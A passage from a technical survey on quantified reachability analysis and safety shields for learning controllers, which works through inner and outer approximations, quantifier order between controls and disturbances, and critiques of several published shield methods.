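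The inner approximation at each time comes from these outer enclosures, not from the previous inner approximation, so it can be empty at one time and non-empty later. The extra computation time comes from the sensitivities. For a quadrotor model with 14 state variables, Goubault and Putot needed 6.3 seconds for the outer approximation alone and 996 seconds for the outer and inner approximations together.

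### The car with two uncertain gains

The earlier car, whose controller has uncertain gains K_p and K_d, shows how the result depends on which parameter counts as the disturbance. Its acceleration is −K_p(x − 1) − K_d v, where x is its position and v its speed. K_p lies between 1.95 and 2.05, and K_d between 2.95 and 3.05. The car starts at a position in [−0.1, 0.1] with a speed in [0, 0.1].

A first-order calculation at time 2 gives the size of each effect on the position. The initial state can shift it by 0.0311 in either direction, K_p by 0.0112 and K_d by 0.0073. The initial state is always under ∃, so its effect counts as positive. The signs of the other two depend on their quantifiers:

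| Condition | Half-width of the set of positions |
|---|---|
| ∀K_p ∀K_d ∃x₀ (minimal) | 0.013 |
| ∀K_p ∃K_d ∃x₀ (robust to K_p) | 0.027 |
| ∀K_d ∃K_p ∃x₀ (robust to K_d) | 0.035 |
| ∃K_p ∃K_d ∃x₀ (maximal) | 0.050 |

Here x₀ is the whole initial state, including the speed. Treating K_d as the disturbance gives the wider robust set because K_p, which can then be chosen in response, has the stronger effect. Goubault and Putot also plot a wider set for robustness to K_d, but they wrongly conclude that the system is less sensitive to K_p. They computed the trajectory and its sensitivities up to time 5 only once, in one second, and obtained all the sets from that computation, because only the signs in the final sum change.

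The 2020 paper applies the theorem to backward sets by reversing time. For a vehicle that must reach a small square after half a second despite disturbances in position and heading, the computation took 2 seconds. For a hovering quadrotor with ten state variables and no disturbance, it took 1.28 seconds with constant controls and 6.49 seconds with time-varying controls. Goubault and Putot found the undisturbed sets very similar to published Hamilton–Jacobi results, but they could only compare pictures. With disturbances, their sets follow the order ∀w∃u.

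### Putting the control first

If the control cannot depend on the disturbance, the program can fix one value of u, compute the states from which that value works for every w, and repeat this for other values. The ∃u∀w set is the union of the results over all u. Goubault and Putot (2019) use this for problems in which the system must reach a goal and avoid an unsafe region. For each control, they take an inner approximation of the states from which the system reaches the goal under every disturbance, and remove an outer approximation of the states from which some disturbance leads it into the unsafe region.

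Suppose that x⁺ = x + wu, with the same ranges as in the product example and the goal [0, 4]. For a fixed u, the next state lies between x + 3u and x + 5u, so the control works from every x in [−3u, 4 − 5u]. This interval is empty for u > 2. The union over all controls is [−6, −1]. With only the controls 1, 1.5 and 2, it is

{−6} ∪ [−4.5, −3.5] ∪ [−3, −1].

Each of these states is certain to reach the goal, so trying only some controls gives a valid inner approximation. It does not give a valid outer one, because an omitted control might work from the missing states. Goubault and Putot call the method convenient only for a finite set of controls. Even then, the number of plans grows quickly. Ten possible values at each of five steps give 100,000 plans.

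### Chains of any length

In 2023, Goubault and Putot extended the theorem to any sequence of quantifiers. They begin with a function that is linear apart from a constant,

f = δ₀ + δ₁x₁ + … + δ_q x_q,

where each variable lies in [−1, 1] and has its own quantifier. The exact set of reachable values is an interval centred on δ₀. To find its half-width, start from zero and go through the quantifiers from last to first. Add |δᵢ| for each ∃ and subtract it for each ∀. If the half-width ever becomes negative, the set is empty.

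The program must check the sign of the half-width at every step. For f = 5x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ with the order ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃, the half-width is 1 − 2 = −1 after the second step, so the set is empty even though the final sum would be 1 − 2 + 5 = 4. The variable x₁ cannot compensate for x₂ because x₁ is fixed before x₂ is known. With the order ∀x₂∃x₁∃x₃, x₁ is chosen after x₂ and can compensate for it, so the set is [−4, 4].

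For nonlinear functions, slopes replace the coefficients. Goubault and Putot, in *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, a set of lecture slides, present the procedure as a game between an ∃-player who widens the interval and a ∀-player who narrows it. For an inner approximation, ∃ adds its smallest contribution and ∀ subtracts its largest. They use the example

g = x₁²/4 + (x₂ + 1)(x₃ + 2) + (x₃ + 3)²

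with the order ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃. At the centre, g = 11. The slopes lie in [0, ½] for x₁, [1, 3] for x₂ and [4, 10] for x₃. The inner half-width is 4 − 3 + 0 = 1, and the outer one is 10 − 1 + ½ = 9.5. The resulting intervals are [10, 12] and [1.5, 20.5], while the exact set is [6, 16.25].

The bounds can be much closer when the slopes vary little. For the vehicle with a free arrival time, whose exact horizontal range is [−0.1, 0.595], Goubault and Putot obtain [−0.095, 0.590] from inside and [−0.1, 0.605] from outside. They also compute a joint inner approximation for all three coordinates, with tolerances of about 0.00013 in vertical position and 0.005 in heading:

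[−0.095, 0.590] × [−0.0925, 0.0925] × [−0.01, 0.01].

Mathematica, which eliminates quantifiers symbolically, ran out of time on this joint problem.

Run time grows moderately with the length of the quantifier chain. A random linear function with 2000 variables and 1000 alternations took 28 seconds. A vehicle with 50 control steps, which gives 104 variables and 51 alternations, took 149 seconds. The linear results are exact, but Goubault and Putot could not estimate the accuracy for the vehicle because sampling so many variables was too slow. *Inner and outer approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (2026) adds higher-order methods that give tighter bounds.

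### Paving the state space with boxes

These methods give the values that a system can reach. To solve the reverse problem of finding the states from which a quantified condition holds, Goubault and colleagues cover the region of interest with boxes. If one test proves that every state in a box satisfies the condition, the program adds the box to the inner approximation. If another test proves that no state does, the program discards the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and tests both halves, stopping when boxes reach a minimum size. The accepted boxes and those still undecided together form the outer approximation.

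Both tests rewrite "f lies in the goal G" as the equation f − z = 0, where z is a new variable in G, quantified with ∃ at the end of the chain. To accept a box, the program quantifies the state with ∀ at the front of the chain and checks that 0 lies in an inner approximation of the values of f − z. To discard the box, it quantifies the state with ∃ instead and checks that 0 lies outside an outer approximation of those values. Goubault and colleagues also derive two equivalent tests for the complement, with every quantifier swapped and G replaced by its complement. When f has several outputs, the tests that use outer approximations are generally stronger.

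Their running example asks for the numbers x such that

p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) lies in [−¼, ¼] for every p in [0, ¼].

The solutions form three separate intervals, near 1, 2 and 3. For the box from 17/18 to 19/18, the inner approximation of f − z is about [−0.042, 0.073]. It contains 0, so the program accepts the box.

Small boxes alone do not remove all the undecided states, because the range of p stays wide. Goubault and colleagues therefore divide the parameter ranges too. With a minimum size of 0.0001, they obtained:

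| Division of parameter ranges | Undecided share | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.16 s |
| Only ∀ or only ∃ in each test | 3.0% | 233 s |
| Both, with midpoints | 0.0% | 31 s |

The midpoint method replaces each piece of an ∃ range by its midpoint when it tests whether to accept a box. The same midpoints must then work for every value of the ∀ parameters and every state in the box, so an accepted state satisfies the stricter condition in which all the ∃ parameters come first. This doesn't affect the running example, which has no ∃ parameter. But suppose that x + u + w must lie in [−½, ½], with u and w in [−1, 1] and the order ∀w∃u. The exact set is [−½, ½], and the test without midpoints can find it. The midpoint test accepts nothing, because no fixed control works for every disturbance. If time is under ∃, the midpoint test also fixes the arrival time, which removes the advantage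 of a reach tube.

### Control examples and limits

Goubault and colleagues tested the algorithm on four control problems:

| Problem | Undecided share | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two gains that make a controller stable | 1.3% | 0.025 s |
| Vehicle, horizontal position | 1.5% | 0.003 s |
| Vehicle, vertical position | 24% | 0.022 s |
| Vehicle, heading | 7.8% | 0.001 s |
| Points at a safe distance from an object moving in a circle | 6.0% | 25 s |
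| The same, with smaller boxes | 0.4% | 3100 s |
| Points at a safe distance from a moving robot hand | 9.2% | 5.3 s |
| The same, with smaller boxes | 0.8% | 291 s |

When the time range was not divided, 93% of the region around the robot hand stayed undecided. In both distance problems, the only quantifier is "for every time", so the most accurate results there do not test alternating quantifiers. The vehicle problem does test them, but it treats each coordinate separately.

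The rule for widening and narrowing also explains the earlier error in the vehicle's starting positions, where a hand calculation wrongly excluded [−0.1, 0]. The calculation used the arrival time to narrow the interval, but time is under ∃ and should widen it. With that corrected, the outer approximation of f − z is about [−1.1, 0.015]. This contains 0, so the box stays undecided and the program must divide it. The corrected tests accept positions from about 0 upward and discard those below −0.015, and the exact boundary of −0.005 lies between these limits.

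None of the examples paves more than two variables at once. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of paved variables, like the number of points in a Hamilton–Jacobi grid. The prototype is interpreted, unoptimised code, so it could be made faster, but this growth would remain. If the solution set has no area or volume, as with a single point or a curve in the plane, the inner approximation is generally empty.

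The quantifiers also range over parameters, not functions of time. To represent changing inputs, the methods hold each input constant over short intervals or describe it in some other way with a finite list of numbers. By the rounding rule, an inner approximation may limit the control in this way but not the disturbance. A program can allow for disturbances that change within an interval by adding a bound on the effect of those changes as another parameter under ∀.

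## Which set a safety shield can rely on

A shield checks each action of a learning controller against a set S of states that satisfy the system's constraints. The shield works if every state x in S has an action u in U that keeps the next state f(x, u, w) in S for every disturbance w in W. This is the one-step ∃u∀w condition with S as the target, so S must be a robust controlled invariant set. The largest such set within the constraints is the infinite-horizon discriminating kernel.

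### Permitted actions

At a state x in S, the shield permits the actions

A(x) = {u ∈ U : f(x, u, w) ∈ S for every w ∈ W}.

S is invariant exactly when A(x) is non-empty for every x in S. If the system starts in S and takes only permitted actions, it stays in S whatever the disturbance.

The invariance proof needs one suitable action per state, but the learner may pick any permitted action, so at run time "there exists u" becomes "for every u in A(x)". Under the definition in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a rule that assigns a set of actions to each state is a shield only if every run that follows the rule is safe. A single wrongly permitted action can break this guarantee, so a program that can only approximate A(x) needs an inner approximation that still contains at least one action for every state in S.

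For the system x⁺ = x + u + w, the shield permits an action u when x + u lies in S ⊖ W. If S = [−1, 1], U = [−2, 2] and W = [−0.5, 0.5], then S ⊖ W = [−0.5, 0.5]. At x = 0.8, the permitted actions run from −1.3 to −0.3. If the learner proposes u = 0, the shield must replace it, because a disturbance of 0.5 would take the state to 1.3, outside S.

A common replacement is the nearest permitted action, here −0.3. Every proposal from −0.3 to 2 then leads to the same action and reward, so the learner gets no signal about how unsafe its proposal was. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and find that a penalty proportional to the size of the correction often improves training.

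### A safe interval without a safe action

If the disturbance range widens to [−1.5, 1.5] while S = [−1, 1] and U = [−2, 2] stay the same, S passes the ∀w∃u test but fails the ∃u∀w test, as in the earlier one-step example with these ranges. A shield that must act before it has information about w then has no permitted action at any state, because for each action the possible next states span a length of 3, and S has length 2.

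A program could therefore return [−1, 1] with a correct proof that it is an inner approximation of the ∀w∃u set, and the shield would still fail. Suppose every disturbance in the range is equally likely and the controller always steers toward the centre, so that x + u = 0. No other choice does better, but the state stays in S with probability only 2/3 at each step and less than 2% over ten steps.

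An inner approximation of the ∃u∃w set is more clearly unsuitable for a safety shield, because some of its states may stay safe only if the disturbance happens to help. In the earlier preview example, x⁺ = 2x + u + w, every state in [−1, 1] passes the ∃u∃w test, but without a forecast of w the controller can keep the system safe only from states in [−0.5, 0.5].

### Deriving the order from the available information

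In the correct quantifier order, everything the shield observes before it acts goes to the left of the control, and everything else goes to the right.

If a sensor measures w before the shield acts, ∀w∃u is the right order, and [−1, 1] is a valid safe set in the width example. The permitted actions then depend on the reading as well as the state; at x = 0.5 with w = 1.2, they run from −2 to −0.7. The shield has to use the reading when it checks each action, because computing S with the ∀w∃u order isn't enough on its own.

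Real sensors have errors. If the reading is ŵ and the true disturbance is ŵ + e, the order is ∀ŵ∃u∀e, because the shield must choose u without knowing e. In the example, the shield can tolerate an error of up to 1 in either direction if it also uses the known range of w, because the disturbances consistent with any reading then span at most 2, the length of S. If the error can be larger, the disturbances consistent with a reading of 0 span more than 2.

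The width example also describes a controller that holds its control for one time unit while the state follows ẋ = u + w. The state must be safe throughout the period, so the order is ∃u∀w(·)∀s, where s runs over the times in the period. For a given initial state and control, the possible states after a period of length Δ span 3Δ, so [−1, 1] can be safe only if Δ ≤ 2/3. It is safe for every such Δ. At x = 1, for example, the control u = −1.5 prevents the state from rising and lets it fall by at most 3Δ ≤ 2. Whether the interval is safe therefore depends on the sampling rate, even when the actuator and disturbance stay the same.

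**Delayed observations.** A disturbance that acts between the measurement and the decision also belongs to the right of the control in the quantifier order. In *Formal Safety Net Control Using Backward Reachability Analysis*, Schürmann, Klischat and colleagues handle this case for a verified controller that supervises an unverified one. They measure the state a fixed time before each decision to allow time for the calculation. From that measurement they compute all the states the system may occupy when the decision takes effect, and from those all the states it may reach by the next decision. The unverified controller may act only if this calculation shows that the constraints hold and that the final set lies inside a set from which the verified controller can take over. If the calculation does not finish in time, the verified controller takes over, so a slow computer reduces performance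 but not safety.

In the width example, a delay d makes the possible final states span 3(Δ + d). With a period Δ of 0.5 and no delay, the span is 1.5, which fits in S. A delay of 0.2 raises the span to 2.1, which is too wide for S, so no control is safe.

Another driver may see the shielded car begin to turn and respond to it. The response w depends on the car's control u, so the order is ∃u∀w. The same order applies if both act at the same moment, since the other driver's action isn't available to the shield when it selects u. If the other driver has visibly moved first, that move can be quantified before u, but later moves can't.

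### When an inner approximation is not invariant

Even with the right order, an inner approximation of a safe set may be useless to a shield. Consider

x⁺ = −x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.1,

and the constraint that x stay in [−1, 1]. The whole interval is invariant, because u = 0 only changes the sign of the state. Suppose that a program returns the subset [0.5, 1]. This is a correct inner approximation, since every state in it is safe. But the next state lies between −1.1 and −0.4, so the system leaves the subset at once. If the shield uses S = [0.5, 1], then A(x) is empty everywhere, even though there is no disturbance at all.

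Each state in the subset has a safe future, but that future passes through states the program left out. If the program also returned [−1, −0.5], the union of the two intervals would be invariant.

Inner approximations don't cause this problem when the system has to reach a goal in a fixed number of steps, because the backward recursion computes a separate target set for each step. But a shield with no time limit has to bring the system back into the same set.

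One fix is to prove that S is invariant. Let P be an inner approximation of the one-step ∃u∀w set with target S. If S ⊆ P, every state in S has a control that keeps the next state in S for every disturbance, so S is invariant. For S = [0.5, 1], the exact one-step set is [−1.1, −0.4], which does not contain S, so the test correctly fails.

In continuous time, the proof has to account for states on the boundary of a closed set. Choi and colleagues point out that a disturbance that reacts to the present control can push such a state slightly outside the set. Their definition of robust invariance therefore requires only that, for any chosen distance and any finite time, some control keeps the state within that distance of the set. A shield based on this definition needs a small margin between S and the unsafe states.

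### Stored backup controllers

The other repair is to store a backup controller with S. The shield then permits an action if, for every disturbance, the backup controller can then return the system to S within N steps without violating the constraints. The system may leave S in the meantime. Once the system is back in S, the backup controller must also be able to keep it safe indefinitely. Invariance of S under that controller guarantees this, but repeated safe returns to S are enough, as in the earlier ellipsoid calculation.

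This repairs the sign-changing example. With S = [0.5, 1] and the backup control u = 0, the state moves from S to [−1, −0.5] and returns to S one step later. At x = 1, the shield can permit any action u between 0 and 0.1, because the state moves to −1 + u and the backup control then takes it to 1 − u, which is in S.

A fixed backup controller also changes the computation, because there is no control left to choose after the proposed action. "There exists u" disappears and only "for every w" remains. The program can then compute an outer approximation of the forward reachable set and check that it satisfies the constraints and ends inside S. Schürmann and colleagues use this to avoid computing inner approximations of backward sets for nonlinear systems. They design controllers offline for short manoeuvres, such as driving straight or turning left, and store each with its start set and end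 set. A manoeuvre can follow another if its start set contains the other's end set. The method can identify only states from which these particular controllers succeed, which can be a small part of the kernel.

The method in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* stores a sequence of sets. Inside the current set, the system may use any control, including one from a learner with no model of the system. When the state reaches the boundary, a safety controller takes over and steers it into the next set. This guarantees safety for at least the horizon of the original calculation, without requiring any single set to be invariant.

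*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a backup controller when the equations of motion are unknown. The shield starts with a linear backup controller and a set invariant under it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, learns the dynamics from data. Before each action, the shield predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for every step up to N, assuming the backup controller takes over after the action. It permits the action if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies in the invariant set.

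Goodall tested the shield in ten simulated environments and measured a safety probability of 1.000 in all of them at the end of training. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate. A proof of safety is of little use to a learner if the invariant set is too small. In the largest environment, a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted, although the robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for survival.

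### Random disturbances

The probability bound for one step of the boat extends to a shield that runs for many steps. Suppose a random disturbance falls outside W with probability at most ε at each step. The shield keeps the state in S as long as the disturbance stays inside W, so the state remains in S for T steps with probability at least 1 − Tε. If the limit ε holds at each step regardless of what happened earlier, the bound improves slightly to (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.0001 and T = 1000, the two bounds are 90% and 90.5%. The true probability can be much higher, since a disturbance outside W does not always push the state out of S. A larger W lowers ε but shrinks S, possibly to the empty set.

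Goodall's theorem adds up failure probabilities in the same way, where ε is the probability that the backup controller fails to bring the system back. Its lower bounds for the ten environments are between 0.90 and 0.99, while the measured value is 1.000.

### Shields built from sampled games

Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shield from a game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks what the system observes next. The system wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out. The shield's guarantee therefore holds only for environments that match the model, just as a robust safe set's guarantee holds only for disturbances in W.

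*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) extends such games to continuous states by dividing the state space into small boxes. The controller picks an action, and an opponent picks any box that the action can reach from some state in the current box. A box is safe if the controller has an action for which every box the opponent can pick is safe. This is the order ∃u∀w, with the exact position inside the box as part of the disturbance. A program finds the safe boxes by starting with all boxes that satisfy the constraints and repeatedly removing those that have no such action. The remaining boxes form an invariant set if the program has the complete list of possible moves between boxes.

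For many nonlinear systems, no algorithm can decide exactly which boxes an action can reach. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate the system from a grid of n evenly spaced points per dimension in each box. Sampling can miss a disturbance or starting position that the opponent could choose, which is unsafe under the rounding rule. In the width example, sampling only w = −0.9, 0 and 0.9 would give outcomes that span 1.8, so the program would wrongly accept [−1, 1] as a safe set.

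Brorholt and colleagues state that their shield is not necessarily safe, and they measure its safety instead. One of their tests concerns a bouncing ball that the controller must keep in motion by hitting it. To test the shield, they used an agent that picks permitted actions at random for a million episodes, because a trained agent might avoid danger by itself and never challenge the shield. They also computed shields with JuliaReach, a tool that gives outer approximations of the possible moves:

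| Method | Box size | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 4 | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Initial state classified as unsafe |
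| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Proved safe |

For the sampled shields without an unsafe run, Brorholt and colleagues report a safety probability of at least 99.9999% with 99% confidence. A million episodes without a violation support only about 99.9995%, the figure they give for their other models. Both figures depend on how often the simulator produces rare disturbances, whereas the JuliaReach shield is safe for all of them.

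### Recent shields and their measured safety

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the order ∃u∀w to systems for which a simulator is available but equations are not. Its value V(x) is the smallest safety margin along the trajectory from x under the best controller and the worst disturbance.

The filter chooses from the controls that keep the worst-case next value at or above β(V(x)), and picks the one closest to the learner's proposal. Here β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. With β(r) = 0.9r, for instance, the value can fall by at most 10% per step. Every state in the largest robust safe set has such a control, because the safest control keeps the worst-case next value at V(x) or above. The next state is also in the safe set, so the same argument applies at every later step.

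This proof needs the exact V, which Oh and colleagues have to approximate with neural networks for a large system. The change from "there exists u" to "for every permitted u" affects the training. They first train a disturbance network against the safest controller, so it learns the worst response to that controller only. This response may be weak against other controls the filter has to evaluate, so they train another disturbance network that takes the proposed control as an input, using many different controllers as opponents. Even so, the learned filter has only a local guarantee, against disturbance policies close to the learned one.

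In simulation, the filter kept a four-legged robot with 36 state variables safe in all 50 trials while an adversary pushed its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in 16% of trials without a filter, and in 38% with a filter that switches to the safest controller only when the worst-case next value is negative. Switching that late leaves no room for errors in the learned V. Fifty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence, and a stronger adversary than the learned one may exist. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the same kind of switching rule for robots whose dynamics and disturbances are hard to write down.

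*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) treats random systems whose transition probabilities are uncertain. The agent picks an action, an adversary picks the probabilities from the range the data allow, and the next state is drawn according to those probabilities. The order is again ∃u∀w, with the probabilities as the disturbance. The shield tracks a budget, which is the allowed probability of a future violation. It permits a choice of action only if, under the worst-case probabilities, the expected budget needed after the step does not exceed the current budget.

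Suppose that the risk budget is 5% and that an action may lead to a state with a 20% risk of a later violation. Based on the data, the probability of reaching that state is between 15% and 30%, with a best estimate of 20%. The best estimate gives a total risk of 4%, so a shield that relies on it permits the action. The worst case gives 6%, so the robust shield does not let the agent take that action with probability 1.

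Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields in three simulated environments, each with two variants. The robust shields met the required safety probability, while shields that relied on best estimates often missed it when the number of samples was small or moderate. With little data, the robust shields earned lower rewards, and in one version of the game Pacman the probability ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. More samples narrowed the ranges and raised the rewards. The ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, so the safety guarantee has the same confidence.

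Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues tested a shield on a real drone in a narrowing canyon in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026). Their one-step backward set has the order ∃u∀w, but they learn the disturbance set W during the flight. A regression model predicts the mean and standard deviation of the coming disturbances, and W extends three standard deviations to each side of the mean. In the narrow part of the canyon, the shield accepted 63.1% of the learner's actions, compared with 24.99% when W was a fixed worst-case range.

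These figures measure freedom to explore, not safety. Hadjiloizou and colleagues conclude that their method does not compromise safety, but they don't report the number of violations. Even if the prediction is perfect and the disturbance is normally distributed, each of its components falls outside three standard deviations about once in 370 steps, or about once every seven seconds at the drone's 50 steps per second. When the shield rejects an action, it substitutes one from a linear controller designed for a drone without disturbances, and there is no proof that this action is safe.

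A learned W can also invalidate the safe set during the flight. In the system x⁺ = 2x + u + w with |u| ≤ 1, the largest safe set for disturbances of size at most ω is [−(1 − ω), 1 − ω]. If the shield assumes ω = 0.2, it lets the state move to 0.7. If the estimate of ω then rises to 0.5, the safe set shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5], which excludes 0.7, so no control is guaranteed to keep the state within the constraints from then on.

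The drone's shield also has a problem with quantifiers. It accepts an action only if the states that may follow lie in the backward set of the drone's current state, so that the drone could return there. However, the published definition of the Minkowski difference requires the shifted point to lie in the target for some disturbance, when it should require this for every disturbance. By the published definition, [−1, 1] ⊖ [−1.5, 1.5] is [−2.5, 2.5] instead of the empty set. This may be only a misprint, but the correct definition would not work here either. The target is a tiny region around the current state, so subtracting any wider W leaves the empty set, and the shield would reject every action. Since the shield accepted most actions, the program must have computed a different set. If it followed the printed definition, it computed the ∃u∃w set, from which the drone may be able to return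 only with a favorable wind.

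## When the gap between inner and outer bounds measures conservatism

When a shield rejects most of a learner's actions, every rejection may be correct, or the shield's safe set may be much smaller than necessary. One way to check is to compare the safe set with an outer bound and attribute the difference to imperfect computation. This works only if both bounds approximate the same quantified set and make the same assumptions about the information available to the control and to the disturbance.

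Suppose S⁻ ⊆ S ⊆ S⁺. The conservatism of S⁻ is the part of S that it leaves out. This part lies in S⁺ and outside S⁻, so the gap between the two bounds is an upper limit on the conservatism.

Now suppose that S⁻ approximates a smaller set R from inside, while S⁺ approximates S from outside. The gap then has three parts:

area(S⁺) − area(S⁻) = [area(S⁺) − area(S)] + [area(S) − area(R)] + [area(R) − area(S⁻)].

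The first and last terms are computational errors. The middle term depends only on the definitions, so a better algorithm cannot reduce it. If the definitions differ only in the quantifier on w, the middle term is the effect of treating the disturbance as an adversary.

The earlier product f = wu, with w in [3, 5] and u in [1, 3], shows all three parts. The exact ∀w∃u set is [5, 9], and the exact ∃u∃w set is [3, 15]. With the slope bounds from 2019, the inner approximation of the ∀w∃u set is the single point 8, and the outer approximation of the ∃u∃w set is [0, 16]. The gap has length 16, of which 4 is outer error, 8 is the effect of the adversary, and 4 is inner error.

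### The boat's areas

Suppose a shield uses the boat's ∃u∀w set, which has an area of 3.5, and a reviewer compares it with the ∃u∃w set, which has an area of 10. Both sets are exact, so none of the 6.5 gap comes from conservatism in the algorithm.

If the boat makes a one-unit trip instead of a single move, the blind-plan set has area 3.5 and the foresight set has area 4. The feedback set lies between them, so feedback can add at most 0.5 to the area of the blind-plan set. The other 6 units of the gap contain states from which the boat reaches the mooring area only if the current is favorable.

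For a fair test of the algorithm, both bounds must approximate the ∃u∀w set. Suppose a program rounds the engines' half-metre range down to 0.4 for the inner bound and up to 0.6 for the outer bound. The bounds then have areas of 2.74 and 4.34, so the reviewer can conclude that the inner bound loses at most 1.6 in area; the true loss is 0.76. Comparing the same inner bound with the ∃u∃w set gives a gap of 7.26, almost ten times the true loss.

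### Gaps that no controller can close

Liu and Ozay (2021), in *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control*, measure how conservative a safe set is by its size, or by the size of the set of actions it permits at a given state. They get an outer bound by treating the disturbance as a second control, which gives the order ∃u∃w. They suggest comparing the volume of this bound with that of the safe set for a short preview, because the difference is the most volume a longer preview could add.

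One of their examples shows how far this limit can be from the real gain. Let x⁺ = u + w, where x and u must stay in [−1, 1] and w ranges over [−5, 5]. A controller that also chose w could move any state to 0 and keep it there, so the outer bound is the whole interval [−1, 1]. A real controller can't choose w, and when w = 5 the next state is at least 4, however early the controller knows w. The robust safe set is therefore empty for every preview length, and the real gain from a longer preview is zero.

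An outer bound with the right quantifiers shows this at once. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive one for systems x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w in which the controller knows the state but not the current disturbance. They ask how large the disturbance must be before no controller can keep the state in a set X. For a horizon of k steps, their simplest test enlarges X by the combined effect of k − 1 controls, then subtracts the combined effect of k disturbances. If the result is empty, no controller can guarantee that the state stays in X for k steps. In the example above, one step is enough, because [−1, 1] ⊖ [−5, 5] is empty.

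The test also works in less obvious cases. Let x⁺ = 2x + u + w, with x and u in [−1, 1] and w in [−ω, ω]. After k steps, the half-width of the set in the test is

2ᵏ⁻¹ − (2ᵏ − 1)ω.

This is negative for ω > 1 when k = 1, for ω > 2/3 when k = 2 and for ω > 4/7 when k = 3. The threshold falls toward 1/2 as k grows, and this limit is exact because the controller can still keep the state in [−0.5, 0.5] at ω = 1/2. For ω = 0.6, the test with k = 3 proves that no robust controller exists, while the ∃u∃w bound is still all of [−1, 1]. A program that returned the empty set would be exact, but it would look as conservative as possible compared with that bound.

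The gap between two different sets can be useful to measure. In their 2023 paper, Liu and Ozay define the "safety regret" of a p-step preview as the distance between the safe set for that preview and its limit as the preview grows. For the same system with ω = 0.5 and x ranging over [−1.5, 1.5], a formula from the 2021 paper gives a safe set of [−0.5, 0.5] without preview, then [−1, 1], [−1.25, 1.25] and [−1.375, 1.375] for previews of one, two and three steps. The limit is [−1.5, 1.5], so the regret starts at 1 and halves with each extra step. Because these sets are exact, the regret measures the value of information, not computational error. As in the earlier preview example, however, only the states in [−0.5, 0.5] are safe under every forecast.

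### States wrongly reported as lost

The opposite error can occur when an engineer uses an inner approximation of the unavoidable set to prove that a shield was right to block an action. The proof works only if the controller cannot escape from any state in the approximation, which depends on how much of the control input the set's definition lets the disturbance respond to.

Suppose that a drone must not be in the interval [−1, 1] at the final time. A gust first shifts it by up to 2 in either direction, and then its motors can shift it by up to 1.5 in either direction. With the order ∀u∃w over whole trajectories, the unavoidable set is

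([−1, 1] ⊕ [−2, 2]) ⊖ [−1.5, 1.5] = [−1.5, 1.5].

From x = 0, for example, the gust can cancel any planned movement of the motors and leave the drone at 0.

A drone with feedback escapes from every state. It measures its position after the gust, then moves 1.5 to the right if the position is zero or positive and 1.5 to the left otherwise, so it always ends at least 1.5 from the centre of the unsafe interval. The ∀u∃w definition lets the gust depend on a motor command the drone has not yet chosen, which is impossible for a real gust.

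A program could therefore return [−1, 1] as a correct inner approximation of the ∀u∃w set, even though the drone can escape from every state in it. The result doesn't prove that it was necessary to refuse an action that leads to one of these states.

The inner method of Wetzlinger and Althoff avoids this mistake by approximating the ∃w∀u set instead. For the drone, [−1, 1] ⊖ [−1.5, 1.5] is empty, so the method finds no lost states. Their outer method gives [−1.5, 1.5], which leaves a gap of length 3. If the aim is to compute the ∀u∃w set, the whole gap is error in the inner bound. If the aim is instead to compute the set that a feedback controller cannot avoid, all of the error is in the outer bound.

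### Proving that a refusal was necessary

To prove that a refusal was necessary, an engineer needs an outer approximation S⁺ of the largest robust controlled invariant set within the constraints. If an action allows some disturbance to take the state outside S⁺, no controller with the same information can guarantee safety from the resulting state.

Take x⁺ = 2x + u + w again, with x and u in [−1, 1] and w in [−0.2, 0.2]. The largest safe set is [−0.8, 0.8]. Suppose that the shield uses the smaller invariant set [−0.7, 0.7], and that two steps of the backward recursion from [−1, 1] supply the outer bound [−0.85, 0.85]. At x = 0.6, the worst disturbance takes the state to 1.4 + u, which has these consequences:

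| Action u at x = 0.6 | Shield's decision | What the outer bound proves |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.7 | Permitted | |
| Above −0.7, up to −0.55 | Refused | Nothing |
| Above −0.55 | Refused | The refusal was necessary |

The exact set would permit actions up to −0.6, so the shield is too cautious only between −0.7 and −0.6. If the engineer instead uses the ∃u∃w bound, [−1, 1], the undecided range extends to −0.4. That bound never wrongly justifies a refusal, because it contains the exact set, but it makes the shield look more cautious than it is.

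*Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) gives two algorithms for controllable linear systems with bounded disturbances. One computes an inner approximation of the largest robust controlled invariant set, and the other computes an outer approximation to any desired accuracy by tolerating a small violation of the constraints. As the outer approximation becomes more accurate, the gap between them approaches the conservatism of the inner approximation.

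The box-splitting algorithm of Goubault and colleagues also bounds a single set from inside and outside, so its undecided boxes measure only what the computation has not resolved.

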